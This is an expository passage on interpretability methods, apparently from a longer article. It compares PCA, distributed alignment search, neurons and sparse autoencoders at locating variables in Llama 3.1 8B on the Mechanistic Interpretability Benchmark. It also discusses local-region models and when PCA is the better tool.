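*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025), tests whether a set of directions contains a particular variable in a model's computation. For example, an addition algorithm carries a one for 17 + 25 but not for 30 + 47. If a few directions contain the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The benchmark measures how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

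With principal components, this intervention changes the activation x of the first input to:

x′ = x + Σₖ mₖ(sₖ′ − sₖ)uₖ

Here sₖ and sₖ′ are the scores of the two inputs on component k, and the mask mₖ is 1 for components to copy and 0 for the others. Mueller and colleagues learn the mask by maximising the share of correct outputs on training examples. Gradient methods can't adjust strictly binary values, so such masks usually take values between 0 and 1 during training and become binary afterwards. The same procedure works for autoencoder features and for neurons, which in this benchmark are the individual coordinates of any activation.

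They also test distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions themselves from the training examples. The simplest baseline copies the whole activation. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | PCA | Autoencoder | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions: answer letter | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
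| Science questions: answer position | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Cities: continent | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| Cities: country | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| Addition: carry | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
| Colour questions: answer letter | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
| Colour questions: answer position | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |

In this model, PCA slightly outperformed neurons at locating the answer position in science questions but otherwise did no better, and autoencoder features never outperformed neurons. Every method had weak results for the carry. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not use such a variable, or may represent it nonlinearly.

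A mask can only select from a fixed set of directions, which helps explain why PCA adds so little. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are principal components, the answer position lies along v = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and an unrelated variable lies along w = (u₁ − u₂)/√2. If two inputs differ by a along v and b along w, copying u₁ alone changes both variables by (a + b)/2, while copying both components transfers both variables completely. No mask can transfer the position alone, but DAS can because it can learn v.

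The activation's coordinates have the same limitation, so PCA would help only if its components aligned better with the variable than those coordinates do. Ranking directions by variance gives no advantage, because the mask can select a component of any rank.

The colour questions are an exception because PCA falls so far behind. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the training set, with only about 100 examples, was too small to give good components. With one activation from each of 110 training prompts, PCA can find at most 109 directions with any variance, while Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Copying all 109 would leave most of the stream unchanged.

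The scores fit this explanation. On the answer letter, PCA did worse than copying the whole activation in all three models, scoring 57% against 61% in Gemma, 65% against 77% in Llama and 22% against 35% in Qwen. If the components had spanned the whole stream, a mask that selected all of them would have matched that baseline, although poor training of the mask could also have lowered the score. PCA did not have this problem on the science questions, which had 2,251 training prompts. Neurons avoid it because they are available without any data.

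### Nonlinear variables and local regions

Teams later competed to find better methods on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two extensions of DAS from a single team. One passes the learned features through a simple nonlinear function during training, and the other also adds a small neural network. For the continent, country and language of a city in Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler version scored 84%, 70% and 72%. DAS had scored 75%, 58% and 63%, and PCA with a mask 62%, 48% and 53%.

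The more powerful version did about equally well on cities, and the simpler one did not improve on DAS for addition. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method can find a variable that the model doesn't contain, because the method may learn to compute the variable itself. Running the method on a randomly initialised model would help check for this.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) keeps the description linear but lets it change from one part of activation space to another. It uses a mixture of factor analysers, which models each activation as belonging to one of many regions:

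x = c_r + W_r z + ε

Here c_r is the centre of region r, the columns of W_r are its main directions of variation, z contains the coordinates along them and ε is noise. With only one region, the method is closely related to PCA. The paper reports that it locates variables better than other unsupervised methods and often steers better than autoencoders.

A single set of principal components can miss the directions in which activations vary locally. Suppose half the activations are centred on (−3, 0) and vary along (1, 1)/√2 with variance 4. The other half are centred on (3, 0) and vary along (1, −1)/√2, also with variance 4. The average covariance matrix within the two groups has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). The distance between the centres adds 9 to the first entry, so the overall covariance matrix has rows (11, 0) and (0, 2), and its principal components lie along the coordinate axes.

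PCA returns the two coordinate axes, which account for 85% and 15% of the variance. The first component separates the regions, but both components are at 45° to the direction in which either region varies. A model with two regions can recover each region's centre and the direction in which it varies. If each region were a topic, PCA would find the difference between the topics but mix the variation within one topic with the variation within the other.

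### Why the rankings differ

PCA came last among the methods compared above for detection, but it came close to neurons in several tests of locating variables. This may be mainly because the detection test used only PCA's first component, whatever the concept was, while the tests of locating variables used a mask trained on examples, which could select any combination of components.

Choosing the feature using labels instead of descriptions raised the autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. There were many features to choose from, about 16,000 in the smaller model and 131,000 in the larger one. A comparable test for PCA would score each of several hundred components on detection in training texts, pick the best component and sign, and test them on new texts.

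The new texts are essential because a search over many directions finds some that score highly by chance. With 72 texts in each class, the AUROC of a useless direction has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The best of 16,000 independent useless directions would typically reach 0.69 on the training texts, but only about 0.5 on new ones.

The comparison also depends on where the concepts come from. Naming tests start with a direction and accept any concept that describes it. The detection and steering benchmark takes its concepts from descriptions of autoencoder features, so each concept has a feature that should match it, although the descriptions are sometimes poor. This gives autoencoders an advantage, because no principal component is similarly expected to match a given concept. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark takes its variables from the tasks, so neither autoencoders nor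 principal components have this advantage.

### When PCA is the better choice

PCA takes much less compute than training an autoencoder. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates in its residual stream, so the covariance matrix contains about 2.7 million distinct numbers, which a program can collect in one pass over the data. An autoencoder with 16,384 features has about 75 million weights and needs many training steps. For the larger model, which has 3,584 coordinates, the covariance matrix contains about 6.4 million distinct numbers, and an autoencoder with 131,072 features has about 940 million weights. Researchers can skip the training by using a public autoencoder, but these exist only for some models and layers.

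PCA is also repeatable. An exact calculation on the same activations returns the same components, apart from their signs, as long as the eigenvalues differ. Autoencoder training starts from random weights, so it can produce different features each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, trained from different random weights, shared only about 30% of their features. PCA is therefore a better starting point for comparing versions of a network, where a researcher wants to see differences between the versions and not between autoencoder training runs.

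Finally, the full set of components reconstructs every activation exactly:

x = μ + Σₖ sₖuₖ

If some principal components are dropped, the average squared error on the same data is the sum of their eigenvalues. Changing one component's score leaves all the other scores unchanged. An autoencoder's features normally don't describe the whole activation, so researchers who set a feature to a new value often add the remaining error back to avoid removing the undescribed part.

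These properties make PCA useful for measuring how concentrated the activations are, finding extreme tokens, compressing activations before another analysis, or ablating a whole subspace. Researchers can do all of this without naming what each component represents. If they already have labelled examples of one concept, the difference of means takes as little compute as PCA and did better in the detection and steering tests.
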